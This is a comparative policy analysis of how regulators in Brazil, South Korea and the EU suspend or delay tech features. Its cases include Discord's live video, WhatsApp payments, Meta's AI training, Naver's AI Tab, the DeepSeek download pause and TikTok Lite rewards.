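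On 15 August Discord said it could not meet the deadline and asked the agency to revoke the order, as Jornal de Brasília's *Discord diz que não consegue cumprir prazo da ANPD e pede revogação* (2026) reported. According to the company, the agency did not explain the technical steps it expected until after it had set the deadline. On 17 August, the last day allowed, Discord switched off video in Brazil, perhaps because turning off all video was easier than separating the forbidden kinds from the permitted ones.

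In its appeal, which became public on 24 August, Discord argued that only a court could impose such a suspension. ECA Digital's penalties include temporarily suspending a company's activities, and Discord reads the law as reserving that penalty for judges. The agency can answer that an urgent measure against one function is not a penalty and leaves the company's other activities alone. Both readings are reasonable, and experts disagreed, according to O Popular's *Suspensão de lives do Discord dificulta crimes mas não resolve problema*. If Discord is right, an agency could fine a company but would need a court order to stop a dangerous feature. If the agency is right, it could suspend a service's main functions one at a time, with much the same result as a block.

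Discord also accused the agency of changing its criterion after imposing the measure, in a dispute centred on encryption, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Discord diz que ANPD mudou critério usado para suspender lives* (2026). The published note discusses encryption at length, so the subject was not new, but the complaint has some force regarding what Discord was supposed to fix. Discord could adjust a badly tuned risk score, but it might have to redesign the product if the agency could not accept private video without some way of detecting abuse.

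Discord offered a compliance plan in place of the suspension, with targets, deadlines and regular reports to the agency. It argued that a single episode could not prove a structural failure. The board rejected the appeal in November, and its rapporteur, Iagê Miola, denied that the suspension rested on an isolated episode, according to Jornal de Brasília's *ANPD rejeita recurso do Discord e mantém suspensão de transmissões ao vivo* (2026).

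### Proving that a feature is off

Before the case reached the board, the agency's inspection department had refused to reconsider, and it notified Discord on 24 September. Part of the refusal concerned whether Discord had really switched the feature off. The company had sent screenshots, a public announcement and information about its internal checks. The agency found this insufficient and wanted technical records, configurations, tests or documents on the system's architecture, according to Macia (2026), in *ANPD mantém suspensão das lives do Discord e cobra provas de bloqueio*. Without such evidence, the agency held, it could not tell whether Discord had complied.

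A screenshot shows what one account saw on one device at one moment. Discord runs on phones, on computers and in web browsers, and the order also covered bots and outside programs. A button can disappear from the screen while the function behind it still accepts requests from a program. The company also has to work out which users are in Brazil, and a user who connects through a server abroad may appear to be in another country.

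Each kind of evidence the agency asked for would show something different. A configuration file shows that the switch for Brazil is off, and a change log shows whether anyone has since turned it back on. Neither covers a function that the switch doesn't control, so the agency might want a description of the architecture that lists every route video can take. Testers can then try each route from a Brazilian connection. Server records could show whether video sessions from Brazil fell to zero after 17 August. Encryption hides what people show one another, but Discord can presumably still tell from its servers that a video session is taking place.

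None of this is unusual for a company that manages its features with switches. The agency could have avoided weeks of argument by listing the evidence in the order. It could also have sent its own testers, who would have found an obvious failure within a day, although no number of failed attempts to use the function would prove that every route to it was closed.

Good evidence also contains details a company has reason to keep secret. Discord had five days to say which parts of the agency's September analysis should stay confidential, and why. Details of how the company detects dangerous groups would help those groups avoid detection. An outside auditor who sees everything and publishes only a conclusion would partly solve this problem, though the public would then have to trust the auditor.

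### A judge lets adults back in

On 3 December, after a hearing with Discord, the agency, the federal government and federal prosecutors, Judge Waldemar Cláudio de Carvalho partly suspended the agency's order. Discord may offer Go Live again, but only to adults whose age it has confirmed, as Estadão's *Discord pode retomar lives para maiores de 18 anos, determina Justiça* reported. The ruling came 113 days after the order and 108 days after Discord switched off the video.

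The judge compared banning adults from live streams to forbidding a tailor's trade because someone had used scissors in a crime. Discord had introduced age checks worldwide in September, and the judge accepted its assurance that they were enough for a partial restart. Discord faces a fine of 1 million reais for each crime against a minor in a live stream and 10 million if a stream shows a minor's death, according to Macia (2026), in *Justiça Federal libera lives do Discord para maiores de 18 anos*. Two police cybercrime units will monitor the platform for six months and report to the court monthly. If minors get in, the judge can revoke the permission at once and could suspend the whole platform.

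The agency objected that a partial restart was unworkable without a guarantee that all the safeguards were in place. It has a point. It argued in August that Discord could not detect abuse in private encrypted video, and an age check does not improve detection. At best, it keeps children out of the places where detection fails. The court also requires Discord to cut off any stream in which it detects signs of self-harm or extreme violence, but the company still can't see the video, so it has to rely on the same behavioural signals and user reports that missed the case in July, unless Discord has improved them.

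But the agency's position had become hard to defend as it applied to adults. By December, millions of Brazilians had been without a lawful feature for more than three months, and the government had brought no similar measure against Telegram or TikTok. When the judge asked about this, the government replied that Discord was the platform people used most for this function and carried the greatest risk. The judge told the government and the prosecutors to say later whether the restrictions should extend to other platforms.

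### WhatsApp payments in 2020

Six years earlier, Brazil's central bank had also suspended a messaging feature after its launch, with much less argument. WhatsApp launched payments in Brazil on 15 June 2020, letting people send money or pay businesses inside a chat. On 23 June, the central bank ordered Visa and Mastercard to suspend these payments or risk fines.

The central bank used its authority over payment systems under a 2013 law. It said that starting such a service without its prior review could do irreparable damage to competition, efficiency and data privacy in the payment system. Addressing the order to Visa and Mastercard also helped. The central bank supervised both companies, and they had far more business in Brazil than this one feature, so they had strong reason to obey. WhatsApp could not move any money without them, so the central bank could know the payments had stopped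 without examining WhatsApp's software.

On 30 March 2021, 280 days after its suspension order, the central bank approved transfers between individuals. A Brazilian subsidiary of Meta, then called Facebook, had by then been authorised as a payment initiator, a company that passes on a customer's payment instructions without holding the money. WhatsApp restarted the transfers in May. The central bank did not approve payments to businesses, which mattered more for revenue, until March 2023.

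As critics noticed at the time, the halt kept WhatsApp's payment service waiting while the central bank launched its own instant payment system, Pix, in November 2020. Pix soon became one of the most common ways to pay in Brazil. The central bank had legitimate reasons to review a payment service with a potential market of more than 100 million users, and the timing doesn't prove that it wanted to protect Pix. But an authority that runs a competing product should not be the only one to decide how long a rival waits.

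### WhatsApp Communities in 2022

On 14 April 2022, WhatsApp announced Communities, a feature that lets administrators link many groups and send announcements to all of them. Brazil was to elect a president that October, and false stories on WhatsApp had been a major issue in the previous election. WhatsApp promised the electoral court, which runs Brazil's elections, not to introduce Communities in the country until after the vote.

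This Brazilian case comes closest to a pre-launch hold, since nobody in Brazil had the feature yet. But no authority ordered the delay. WhatsApp withheld the feature in Brazil under political pressure, though the parties disagreed about how much. President Jair Bolsonaro, who was running for re-election, attacked the delay as an unacceptable deal between the company and the court. WhatsApp then insisted that it had chosen the date itself for business reasons. Federal prosecutors later recommended waiting until 2023, because unrest could come after the vote as well as before it.

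WhatsApp's promise was a smaller concession than it seemed. The company did not launch Communities worldwide until 3 November 2022, four days after the second round of the Brazilian election, so during the campaign it was withholding a feature that it had not yet released generally anywhere. Brazilians got Communities in late January 2023, about twelve weeks after other countries. WhatsApp did not need permission to launch the feature in Brazil, and it is not known to have changed the feature to win approval.

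### Meta's AI training in 2024

The ANPD's July 2024 measure against Meta applied to a use of data rather than a function that people could see. On 26 June, a new privacy policy took effect that let Meta train AI on what Brazilians had posted publicly on its services. On 2 July, the agency ordered Meta to stop using personal data for this purpose (Weatherbed, 2024, *Brazil*). Meta had paused similar plans in Europe weeks before. The Brazilian measure was a suspension after launch, since the policy was already in force.

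The agency acted under Brazil's general data protection law. It doubted that Meta had a valid legal ground for the training, thought users had received too little information and that objecting was too hard, and was worried about children's data. Meta faced a fine of 50,000 reais for each day it disobeyed the order. In mid-July the company also switched off its generative AI tools in Brazil, which the agency had not demanded. Meta may have wanted legal certainty before offering them, or wanted Brazilians to feel the order's consequences.

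The agency lifted the suspension on 30 August, after 59 days, when Meta accepted a compliance plan. Meta agreed to notify users by email and in its apps, to provide a simpler objection form that people without an account could also use, and to exclude data from users under 18 until the agency reached a final decision. These terms directly addressed most of the agency's complaints, but only some were easy to check. Anyone can look for a notification or fill in a form, but it is much harder for an outsider to tell whether a company has left a teenager's photos out of a training set than whether a video button works.

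Later that year the agency suspended one feature of TikTok, a feed that people could watch without registering. Sabbat (2024) records in *Voto nº 9/2024/DIR-AS/CD* that TikTok's appeal had suspensive effect, meaning that the order did not bind the company while the appeal was pending. The board partly granted the appeal on 20 December, less than four weeks after TikTok filed it. Discord had asked for the same temporary relief but had to keep its video off throughout.

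### What a formal order adds to a letter

| Case | Instrument | Legal power | Time before the order | Length of the halt | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discord live video, 2026 | Post-launch suspension | ECA Digital, with the administrative procedure law | 5 days after the agency opened the case, about 7 years after launch | 113 days until a court partly lifted it | Limited the feature to adults with a confirmed age |
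| WhatsApp payments, 2020 | Post-launch suspension | 2013 payments law | 8 days after launch | 280 days until approval of transfers between individuals | Obtained authorisation for a payments subsidiary |
| WhatsApp Communities, 2022 | Delay chosen by the company | None | No order | About 12 weeks after the worldwide launch | Only the date |
| Meta's AI training, 2024 | Post-launch suspension of a data practice | Data protection law | 6 days after the policy took effect | 59 days | Notices, a simpler objection form, no minors' data |

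Because the ANPD published written reasons, Discord could dispute the figure of 200 viewers, and anyone can now weigh the agency's argument about false alarms. Written reasons also constrain the agency. The ANPD argued that the problem was undetectable abuse in private video, so it could not easily justify keeping the feature off for an unrelated purpose.

Discord could look up the fine for refusing in the statute, while WhatsApp in India had to guess what would happen if it refused the ministry. Knowing the fine doesn't always make a formal threat stronger, because uncertainty can frighten a company more. A fine of 50,000 reais a day is trivial for Meta, which probably complied because it feared a longer conflict with a regulator that would supervise it for years.

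Discord could appeal, but the process was slow. The inspection department and then the board took almost three months in total, during which Discord could not offer the feature. Even a complete victory in November would not have given users back those months. A deadline for the appeal would have helped, as would letting the order lapse unless the board confirmed it. The court did eventually narrow the measure. No one has been able to narrow India's letter, because WhatsApp never challenged it.

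The conditions for lifting the suspensions varied most. Meta knew exactly which notices and forms it had to produce, and got permission in two months. Discord had to show "effective" safeguards in proportion to the risk, but the ANPD set no limit on how many dangerous streams its system could miss and no test for its age checks. Judge Carvalho observed that Brazil has no rules on how age checks should work, although the law requires companies to protect children. Nearly four months after the ANPD had made the feature's return depend on meeting its criteria, he invited the agency to tell the court which criteria it considers necessary.

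## Reviewing a feature with the company before launch, as South Korea does

Brazil's judge had to ask the regulator which criteria Discord should meet. In South Korea, a company can settle that question before launch through the prior adequacy review run by the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC). The review is voluntary, and companies avoid penalties as long as they carry out the agreed safeguards.

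By May 2026 the commission had decided 20 cases, two of them for foreign companies, according to 박. But the scheme covers only companies that ask for a review. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, launched its chatbot app in South Korea in January 2025 with a privacy policy in Chinese and English only. Within about a month, the commission persuaded DeepSeek to stop new downloads.

### How the review works

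The commission proposed the review in August 2023, when companies feared falling behind in AI but could not tell which personal data they were allowed to use, according to Asia Business Daily's *Eliminating Personal Data Infringement While Preserving the AI Ecosystem*. A pilot followed in October. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted PIPC operating regulations for Prior Appropriateness Review System* dates the full operating rules to 27 March 2024. The commission issued them as a notice, a regulation that a Korean agency can make without a vote in parliament. A company can still launch without applying for review, but it then runs the ordinary risk that the commission will later find a breach of the Personal Information Protection Act.

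Applicants are usually companies that are still planning or developing a service and don't know whether it would comply with the act. Public bodies can apply too, and the PIPC runs a help desk that directs them to the review and other schemes.

The company must explain which personal data the service will use and how. Officials compare the plan with the act and discuss changes with the company, which can propose alternatives. The commissioners then vote on the result at a plenary meeting. A favourable decision confirms that the service can comply with the act if the company adds the agreed safeguards. After the launch, the commission asks for evidence that the company has added them, and it may inspect.

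It's hard to say how long the process takes, because reports on the best-known cases give the date of the decision but not of the application. Meta announced a face-recognition tool in October 2024 and received Korean clearance for it on 28 May 2025, so that review took at most about seven months, unless Meta applied before it announced the tool. The total of 20 also counts decisions rather than applications, so it leaves out any company that withdrew when the talks went badly.

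The promise not to penalise a company presumably holds only if the company described the service accurately. It covers only the privacy act, so the company still has to comply with other laws, including South Korea's AI Basic Act. A company in the prior adequacy review has to follow the ordinary law, and gets help working out what it requires. South Korea offers exemptions through a separate "regulatory sandbox", in which a company can release a product without following all the existing privacy rules while it tests the product, as Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) explains.

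### Naver's personalised search

Naver, which runs South Korea's best-known search engine, asked the commission to review AI Tab, a feature that answers questions in a chat. AI Tab personalises its answers using a person's search history, shopping and other activity on Naver, including public posts on blogs and in online communities.

The commission cleared AI Tab on 27 May 2026 with conditions, which MLex's *Naver's 'AI Tab' clears South Korean adequacy review ahead of launch* (2026) summarises. Naver had to give users a clear way to opt out, tell them what personal information it uses, and add protection against misuse and leaks. It also had to prevent AI Tab from inferring or using sensitive information, and keep bank account and credit card numbers out of its answers.

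Some of these conditions are much easier to test than others. A tester can opt out and see whether the answers still reflect old purchases, or put an invented card number into a test account and try to make the chatbot repeat it. Inferences are harder to test. Korean law treats health information as sensitive, and a search engine that starts recommending pregnancy vitamins may have inferred something about a user's health without stating it. To catch that, testers would need to compare answers across many similar accounts, and someone would have to decide how many such inferences to tolerate.

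Paying members had been using a beta version of AI Tab since 27 April, before the commission cleared it (박, 2026, *장소 추천·예약까지 한 번에...네이버, AI탭 써보니*). It's unclear whether the beta already used members' histories in the way the commission was reviewing. If it did, the review came before the general release but not before the first real use. Naver opened AI Tab to everyone on 26 June, 30 days after the clearance, and about three weeks later it had passed 10 million users (정, 2026, *이 아파트 실거주 후기는"⋯네이버 대화형 검색 AI탭, 맞춤 정보 고도화*). A serious flaw would have reached a large part of the country within a month, which is a good argument for reviewing the feature before launch.

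The feature has also kept changing. In July, Naver announced an agent that would recommend property based on a user's assets, and another that would give personalised health advice. By early December, AI Tab accepted spoken questions and could look up a user's flight bookings and recent purchases, according to *네이버 대화형 검색 'AI탭' 찾는 이용자 늘어⋯음성으로 질문·요청도 가능* (정, 2026). The commission's May review covered shopping history, but personalised health advice comes very close to the sensitive information that the commission told Naver not to infer. Because the scheme is voluntary, Naver has to decide for itself whether a new function needs another review. The earlier promise presumably doesn't protect functions that the commission never examined.

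### Meta's search for fake celebrity ads

Meta's tool looks for scam ads and accounts that use celebrities' faces without permission, often to promote investments. If a celebrity consents, Meta stores a set of numbers describing their face. When Meta suspects that an ad or account is impersonating someone, it takes the same measurements from the faces there and compares them with the celebrity's. If they match, Meta can delete the ad or block the account. The process allows for human review and objections.

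The celebrity has agreed to this, but an ad may show someone else who has not, and the safeguards mostly concern those people. Meta agreed to use their facial measurements for a single comparison and delete them immediately afterwards, according to Asia Business Daily's *Stop Celebrity Impersonation Ads*. It may use the technology only to check whether a face belongs to the celebrity, and it must tell users that it may process photos from ads and public profiles this way.

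Meta also agreed to give the commission server logs and other evidence after launch. It knew in advance what it would have to show, whereas Brazil's regulator and Discord argued for weeks about what would prove compliance. The logs should show whether Meta's systems deleted the measurements on time. They can't prove that no copy survives elsewhere, so the commission still has to trust Meta somewhat or send inspectors who know where to look.

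Meta had good reason to ask first. In 2021 the commission fined it 6.46 billion won ($5.5 million) for creating face-recognition templates of 200,000 users without proper consent, and in 2024 it fined Meta another 21.6 billion won for collecting sensitive data. Biometric Update's *Meta cleared to fight ‘celeb-bait’ ads with facial recognition in South Korea* recounts both cases. The tool was also fairly easy for a regulator to like because it protects people from fraud. The commission would probably find it much harder to agree on safeguards for a feature that used the same facial data to make money.

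### Checking the agreed safeguards

The commission chose six services for its 2026 inspection based on how many users they had and how far their launch and operation had progressed. Besides Naver's search and Meta's tool, it chose a facial payment system from Viva Republica, which runs the finance app Toss, and the virtual phone numbers that SK Telecom provides for public surveys. The other two were a telecoms industry system that verifies callers' numbers and an unnamed company's tool that turns medical consultations into written records.

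Inspectors reviewed documents and visited sites to check whether the companies informed users and gave them a choice, encrypted important data, had proper arrangements with contractors, and avoided using the data for other purposes. All six passed. The scheme had already guided 15 services by September 2025, according to MLex's *South Korea's PIPC says companies credit pre-launch reviews with cutting legal uncertainty* (2025), so these six were a minority of those reviewed.

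One of the six also cut the time it keeps its main personal data by at least 75%, which the agreed plan had not required. The commission presents this as proof that concerns raised after launch can lead to better protection. It may be right, but the cut reflects less well on the original review, which had accepted a retention period at least four times as long as the one the company later adopted. The percentage also means little without the actual period, since a cut from four years to one matters much more than a cut from four days to one.

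The fact that all six services passed is weak evidence about the rest. If a quarter of all reviewed services had failed to carry out their plans, six chosen at random would still all pass about 18% of the time (0.75⁶). The commission also did not choose these six at random, and their owners, who had volunteered for scrutiny, were probably more careful than most companies.

The commission checked whether companies kept their promises, but not whether those promises protected anyone. To measure protection, it would need to count complaints or leaks and compare reviewed services with similar ones that skipped the review. The commission was also judging its own scheme, since it negotiated the safeguards, chose the services, inspected them and announced the results. This doesn't suggest that the findings are false, but they would be far more convincing if an outside auditor could choose the services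 and publish the failures.

Between 23 and 30 October 2026, the commission surveyed six companies that had gone through a review since September 2025, a different group from the six it inspected. All six surveyed companies said the review had helped resolve regulatory uncertainty. But the feedback also included a warning that launch dates could slip if the commission asked a company to consider an alternative that required major changes. The commission responded that it would examine the main issues earlier.

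The warning may be more informative than the praise. These companies still answer to the regulator that questioned them, so they had little reason to complain unless the problem mattered to them. The warning also shows how a voluntary review can work like a hold. If the regulator asks for major changes to a feature, the company can legally launch it anyway, but it would do so without the promise of protection, and the regulator would already know which feature to investigate.

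### Stopping new downloads of DeepSeek

DeepSeek's app had already spread widely by 31 January 2025, when the commission asked the company how it handled personal data and began its own analysis. On 10 February DeepSeek named a Korean law firm as its local agent, admitted that it had not paid enough attention to Korean law, and offered to cooperate. The commission recommended a pause, and at 6 p.m. on 15 February the app disappeared from Google's and Apple's Korean stores.

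In February officials said the commission had recommended the pause because the necessary changes would take time. In April Nam Seok, who led the investigation, stressed that DeepSeek had stopped downloads voluntarily and not because of a formal commission decision, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data*. Both accounts can be true. People already had the app, so the pause was not a pre-launch hold, and the commission issued no order, so it was not strictly a post-launch suspension. It also stopped distribution of the whole app rather than one feature.

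DeepSeek was still under pressure. Nam said he knew of no other country where the company had stopped voluntarily, and noted that Italian authorities had suspended the service immediately after its release. Lee (2025) reported in *DeepSeek's data practices trigger regulatory action in South Korea* that when the commission later issued its recommendations, it said it might open a formal investigation or take other measures if DeepSeek refused them.

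The pause did little to protect existing users, who could keep using the app. The website also stayed open, so newcomers could presumably use DeepSeek through a browser. Nam said that blocking existing users would be difficult because of the nature of the internet, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek App 'New Downloads' Suspended*. The commission could only advise people to delete the app or keep personal information out of their questions. This advice offered little protection, since people often ask chatbots about personal matters.

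This gap mattered because, the commission found, DeepSeek had been sending data to three companies in China and one in the United States without users' consent. It sent the text of users' questions to Volcano, a cloud company owned by TikTok's parent, ByteDance. DeepSeek said it used Volcano to improve security and the user experience, but the commission found no need to send the questions. Asia Business Daily reports that DeepSeek stopped sending them on 10 March, while RFA's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) gives 10 April. On either date, the most worrying practice may have continued for weeks after the pause began.

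Nobody knows exactly how many people this affected. RFA reports the commission's estimate of 1.5 million users, along with a figure of about 50,000 users a day over one month. Multiplying 50,000 by 30 days gives exactly 1.5 million, so the estimate may count regular users many times. But Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025) cites a market researcher's estimate of 1.2 million smartphone users in one week of January.

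The commission conducted a preliminary inspection. A 2023 amendment to the privacy act had given it this power so that it could look for risks and prevent violations, according to the law firm Hwawoo (2023). It approved the findings on 23 April. DeepSeek had 10 days to accept the main recommendations, which would then count as a formal corrective order, and 60 days to report what it had done. The commission also planned at least two follow-up checks.

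DeepSeek did not have to wait for these checks before resuming downloads. Nam said the company could decide when to resume them if it accepted and carried out the recommendations. DeepSeek brought the app back on 28 April after a 72-day suspension, five days after the commission's decision. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reported that the company had only partly accepted the recommendations.

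| What the commission wanted | The position when downloads resumed |
|---|---|
| A privacy policy in Korean | DeepSeek had published one, with a section on Korean law |
| A legal basis for sending data abroad | The policy named the destinations and said users could refuse |
| A way for users to keep their questions out of AI training | DeepSeek had added one |
| Protection for children under 14 | DeepSeek had added an age check and said it did not serve them |
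| Deletion of the questions already sent to Volcano | The commission had not been able to verify it |

The easiest items to check were finished, but the deletion, which probably mattered most to people who had already used the app, was still uncertain. If the commission had required proof of deletion before the app returned to the stores, DeepSeek would have had a strong reason to provide it quickly. By letting the app return without that proof, the commission gave up this leverage and had to rely on the 60-day report and the threat of further action.

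### Whether companies would volunteer without a threat

The value of a promise not to penalise a company depends on the penalty it might otherwise face, and the commission has made that penalty credible. *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*, an article from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, reports that the commission has repeatedly fined large companies and has ordered the destruction of an AI model that a company trained on unlawfully obtained data. Since September 2026 the commission has been able to fine companies up to 10% of turnover for serious or repeated violations, according to 방 (2026) in *송경희 개보위원장 "개인정보 제도, AI시대 부합 검토 및 개선*.

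According to the law firm Shin & Kim (2026), the higher limit applies only to companies that break the law again within three years, deliberately or through gross negligence, and to serious incidents with at least 10 million victims. Few new features have that many users, but AI Tab reached 10 million within about three weeks. Companies with very large audiences or, like Meta, a history of fines therefore have the most to gain from a review.

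No Korean case shows whether companies would join the scheme without the threat of penalties, because the privacy act already covered every company that took part. Some would probably still join. A hospital software company that wants to comply with the law but can't interpret it gets free advice, and perhaps a selling point. But a company with no local staff, no Korean revenue and a product that is spreading quickly has little reason to delay its launch for months. DeepSeek looked much like such a company in January 2025, and it began to cooperate only after the commission had written to it.

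If penalties become severe enough, launching without a review will look reckless, and the voluntary scheme will in effect become a licensing requirement that parliament never approved. The commission could not keep up with that at its present pace. It made twenty decisions between October 2023 and May 2026, fewer than eight a year, while a single large company in South Korea may release more new features than that in a month.

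The commission also wants a faster way to deal with companies that don't volunteer for review. A bill introduced in February 2026 would let it order a company to stop an infringement before confirming a violation, much as Brazil's regulator did with Discord. In July the bill was still in a parliamentary committee (방, 2026, *개보위, AI개발 리스크 해소 '안심 지원 체계' 구축*). The lack of this power may explain why the commission only recommended a pause to DeepSeek. With it, the commission could have ordered the company to stop sending questions to Volcano and left the rest of the chatbot running, which would have protected existing users better than removing the app from the stores.

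## Delaying a launch through data protection and platform law in the European Union

European regulators already have the kind of emergency power that South Korea's commission wants from parliament, but they have rarely needed to use it to stop a new feature. Facebook (now Meta) postponed two European launches and Google postponed one after the Irish data protection regulator raised concerns. TikTok switched off a rewards programme two days after the European Commission threatened to suspend it. None of these companies had been ordered to stop. In 2026 Apple kept its new Siri off European iPhones and blamed EU law, while the Commission said the decision was Apple's alone.

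### The powers regulators can use against one feature

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, requires a company to assess the risks before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to endanger people's rights. The company writes this data protection impact assessment itself, describing what it will do with the data and why, along with the risks and safeguards. It has to consult the regulator first only if a high risk remains that it can't reduce, and the regulator then normally has eight weeks to answer. A company that considers its safeguards sufficient can therefore launch without showing the assessment to anyone, although the regulator can demand to see it.

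Regulators can also order a company to stop using the data. In cross-border cases, this is mainly the job of the authority in the country where the company has its European headquarters, which for Meta, Google and TikTok is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). The DPC's formal orders usually come too late to affect a launch. In a case summarised by the legal database Casemine, the DPC fined TikTok €530 million and ordered it to suspend access from China to Europeans' data. The suspension was to begin only six months after the decision, and TikTok appealed.

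In an emergency, any national authority can impose provisional measures in its own territory for up to three months. Hamburg's authority did this in 2021 by banning Facebook from processing WhatsApp users' data after WhatsApp changed its terms, according to SCL's *EDPB adopts urgent binding decision regarding Facebook Ireland case* (2021). It then asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, for lasting measures, but the board refused. The DPC can act faster by asking Ireland's High Court for an urgent suspension, as it did in August 2024 over the training of X's chatbot Grok.

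The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers many harms besides privacy violations, including harm to mental health, but its strictest duties apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess their risks every year and before they deploy functions "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks, under Article 34 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties and can order interim measures if users are at urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence points, at first sight, to a breach. Such an order must have an end date, which the Commission can extend, according to the text of Article 70 in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*.

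Neither law generally makes a company wait for approval, but a duty to assess risks lets the regulator object quickly. The regulator doesn't have to prove that a feature is harmful if it can show that the company never properly assessed its risks.

The companies behind Facebook Dating, Bard and Meta AI chose to delay their launches under regulatory pressure. TikTok had already launched its rewards programme in France and Spain, so it suspended the programme there and held it back in the rest of the EU.

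| Feature | Who objected | Order issued? | Length of the delay | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook Dating, 2020 | Irish DPC | No | About 8 months | Unclear |
| Google Bard, 2023 | Irish DPC | No | About 4 weeks | More information for users and more control over their data |
| Meta AI, 2024–25 | Irish DPC | No | About 9 months for the assistant, 11 for training on Europeans' posts | A text-only assistant at first; better notices, an easier objection form and data filters for the training |
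| TikTok Lite rewards, 2024 | European Commission | No, but the Commission threatened one | Permanent | TikTok withdrew the programme |

### Facebook Dating and Bard

Facebook planned to launch its dating service in Europe on 13 February 2020. It first told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) about the launch on 3 February, and sent no information about its impact assessment. On 10 February, DPC officers inspected Facebook's Dublin office and gathered the documents. Facebook told the DPC the next night that it had postponed the launch, according to the regulator's *DPC statement on Facebook dating feature* (2020).

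According to Rappler, Facebook said it had completed the assessment before the planned launch and shared it when the DPC asked. If so, Facebook may not have broken the law, since a company doesn't usually have to submit its assessment unprompted. But ten days is very little time for the DPC to examine a service that would collect data on whom people want to date.

In its statement, the DPC criticised the late notice and the missing documents but named no flaw in the feature itself. Facebook launched Dating in Europe that October. It's hard to tell whether the company spent those eight months fixing privacy problems, completing paperwork or working on something else, because the statement included no release condition to compare the final version against.

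Google ran into the same trouble three years later with Bard, its chatbot, since renamed Gemini. In June 2023 the DPC's deputy commissioner, Graham Doyle, said that Google had only recently told the regulator it would launch Bard in the EU that week. Silicon Republic reported that the DPC had received neither a detailed briefing nor an impact assessment. Google paused the launch and said it was talking to regulators, according to *Google delays Bard AI tool rollout in EU* (Clark, 2023). Italy had temporarily blocked ChatGPT that spring, so Google knew that regulators might block Bard if it launched before answering their questions.

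Google announced Bard's European launch on 13 July, about four weeks late. The DPC said Google had made several changes, mainly to inform users better and give them more control. People could now find out how Google used their data and opt out of some uses, according to Akin Gump's *Google announced it would roll out its AI chatbot, Bard* (2023). Notices and settings like these are real improvements that a company can make fairly quickly, which may be why the delay was so short.

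The changes mostly concerned what Google did with data from Bard's users. On 12 September 2024, 14 months after the launch, the DPC turned to how Google had used personal data to build the model. It announced an inquiry into whether Google should have assessed the risks before developing PaLM 2, a model that Google had used to run Bard (Data Protection Commission, 2024). Because Bard had already launched, the DPC could no longer use a launch date to get quick answers.

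### Meta AI

Meta gave the DPC more warning. In March 2024 it told the regulator it planned to train its AI models on what adults in Europe had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram. The Hamburg data protection authority (2024) reported that the training would start on 26 June and use posts, photos and captions, and it advised users who disagreed to object before then. The timing mattered because a developer can't easily remove one person's posts from a trained model.

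On 14 June, after talks with the Data Protection Commission (DPC), Meta paused the plan. In *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024), the regulator welcomed "the decision by Meta" and mentioned no order. According to Silicon Republic, Meta said that the DPC had requested the pause, that the request disappointed it, and that the pause was a "step backwards for European innovation".

The DPC had asked Meta to delay the training, but Meta also held back its assistant, saying that without local data it could offer Europeans only "a second-rate experience", as Mobile World Live reported. The assistant may have been worse without that data, but in March 2025 Meta released a text-only version in Europe anyway, using a model that it had not trained on European users' posts. Delaying the assistant was therefore largely Meta's choice.

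Meta had to wait 335 days, until 27 May 2025, to start the training. Much of that time went into getting European regulators to agree. In September 2024 the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board for a formal opinion on AI models, which it issued in December. Meta then revised its plan, and the DPC collected comments from the other national authorities and made recommendations.

The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists what Meta changed. Meta gave users clearer and earlier notice, and an easier objection form that also worked inside the apps. It added measures to remove identifying details from the training data and to filter the data and the model's output. It also updated its risk assessments and agreed to report by October 2025 on how well the safeguards worked.

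Meta could still train on adults' public posts unless they objected, although privacy campaigners had wanted it to ask for permission first. Brazil's regulator used a formal order to get a simpler objection form and better notices from Meta in 59 days. The Irish talks took more than five times as long but added technical safeguards, which may protect people better than a form that many will never fill in.

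### TikTok Lite's rewards

TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a separate version of its app, in France and Spain in April 2024. Its rewards programme gave adults points for watching videos, liking posts, following creators, inviting friends and logging in every day. Users could exchange the points for gift cards, or for virtual coins to tip creators. The Commission feared that the programme would encourage addictive use, and that children would take part because TikTok didn't check ages effectively.

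*European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok* (Lacourt, 2024) reports that on 17 April the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to produce its risk assessment. TikTok missed the deadline, which was reasonable if the company had done the assessment before launch, as the Commission believed it should have.

On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings, demanded the assessment by the next day and announced that it intended to suspend the rewards throughout the EU. TikTok had until 24 April to argue against the suspension and risked a fine of up to 1% of its annual turnover if it didn't provide the information (European Commission, 2024).

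TikTok suspended the rewards on 24 April, initially for 60 days. New users lost access at once and existing users by 1 May at the latest, and TikTok paused the launch in other member states (European Commission, 2024). TikTok said it was acting "voluntarily", according to Euronews' *TikTok suspends rewards in Lite app in the wake of EU probe* (2024). Nobody had ordered it to stop, but it acted on the last day it had to argue against a compulsory suspension, so the threat of one very probably caused the decision.

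TikTok's defence showed a weakness in the DSA. The company argued that it didn't need a full assessment because a preliminary analysis had found that the programme was unlikely to have a critical impact. The European Commission disagreed, according to *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 5 sierpnia 2024 r* (2024), the Polish summary of its final decision.

TikTok had evidently considered the question before the launch. Mateescu (2025), in *Document related to the COMMISSION DECISION of 5.8.2024 Tik Tok*, quotes a passage from the decision about a TikTok risk report dated 31 March 2024. The company thus made the first judgment about whether its feature was risky enough to need a full assessment, and it had a commercial interest in deciding that it wasn't. The Commission could correct that judgment only after it heard about the feature, when people were already collecting points.

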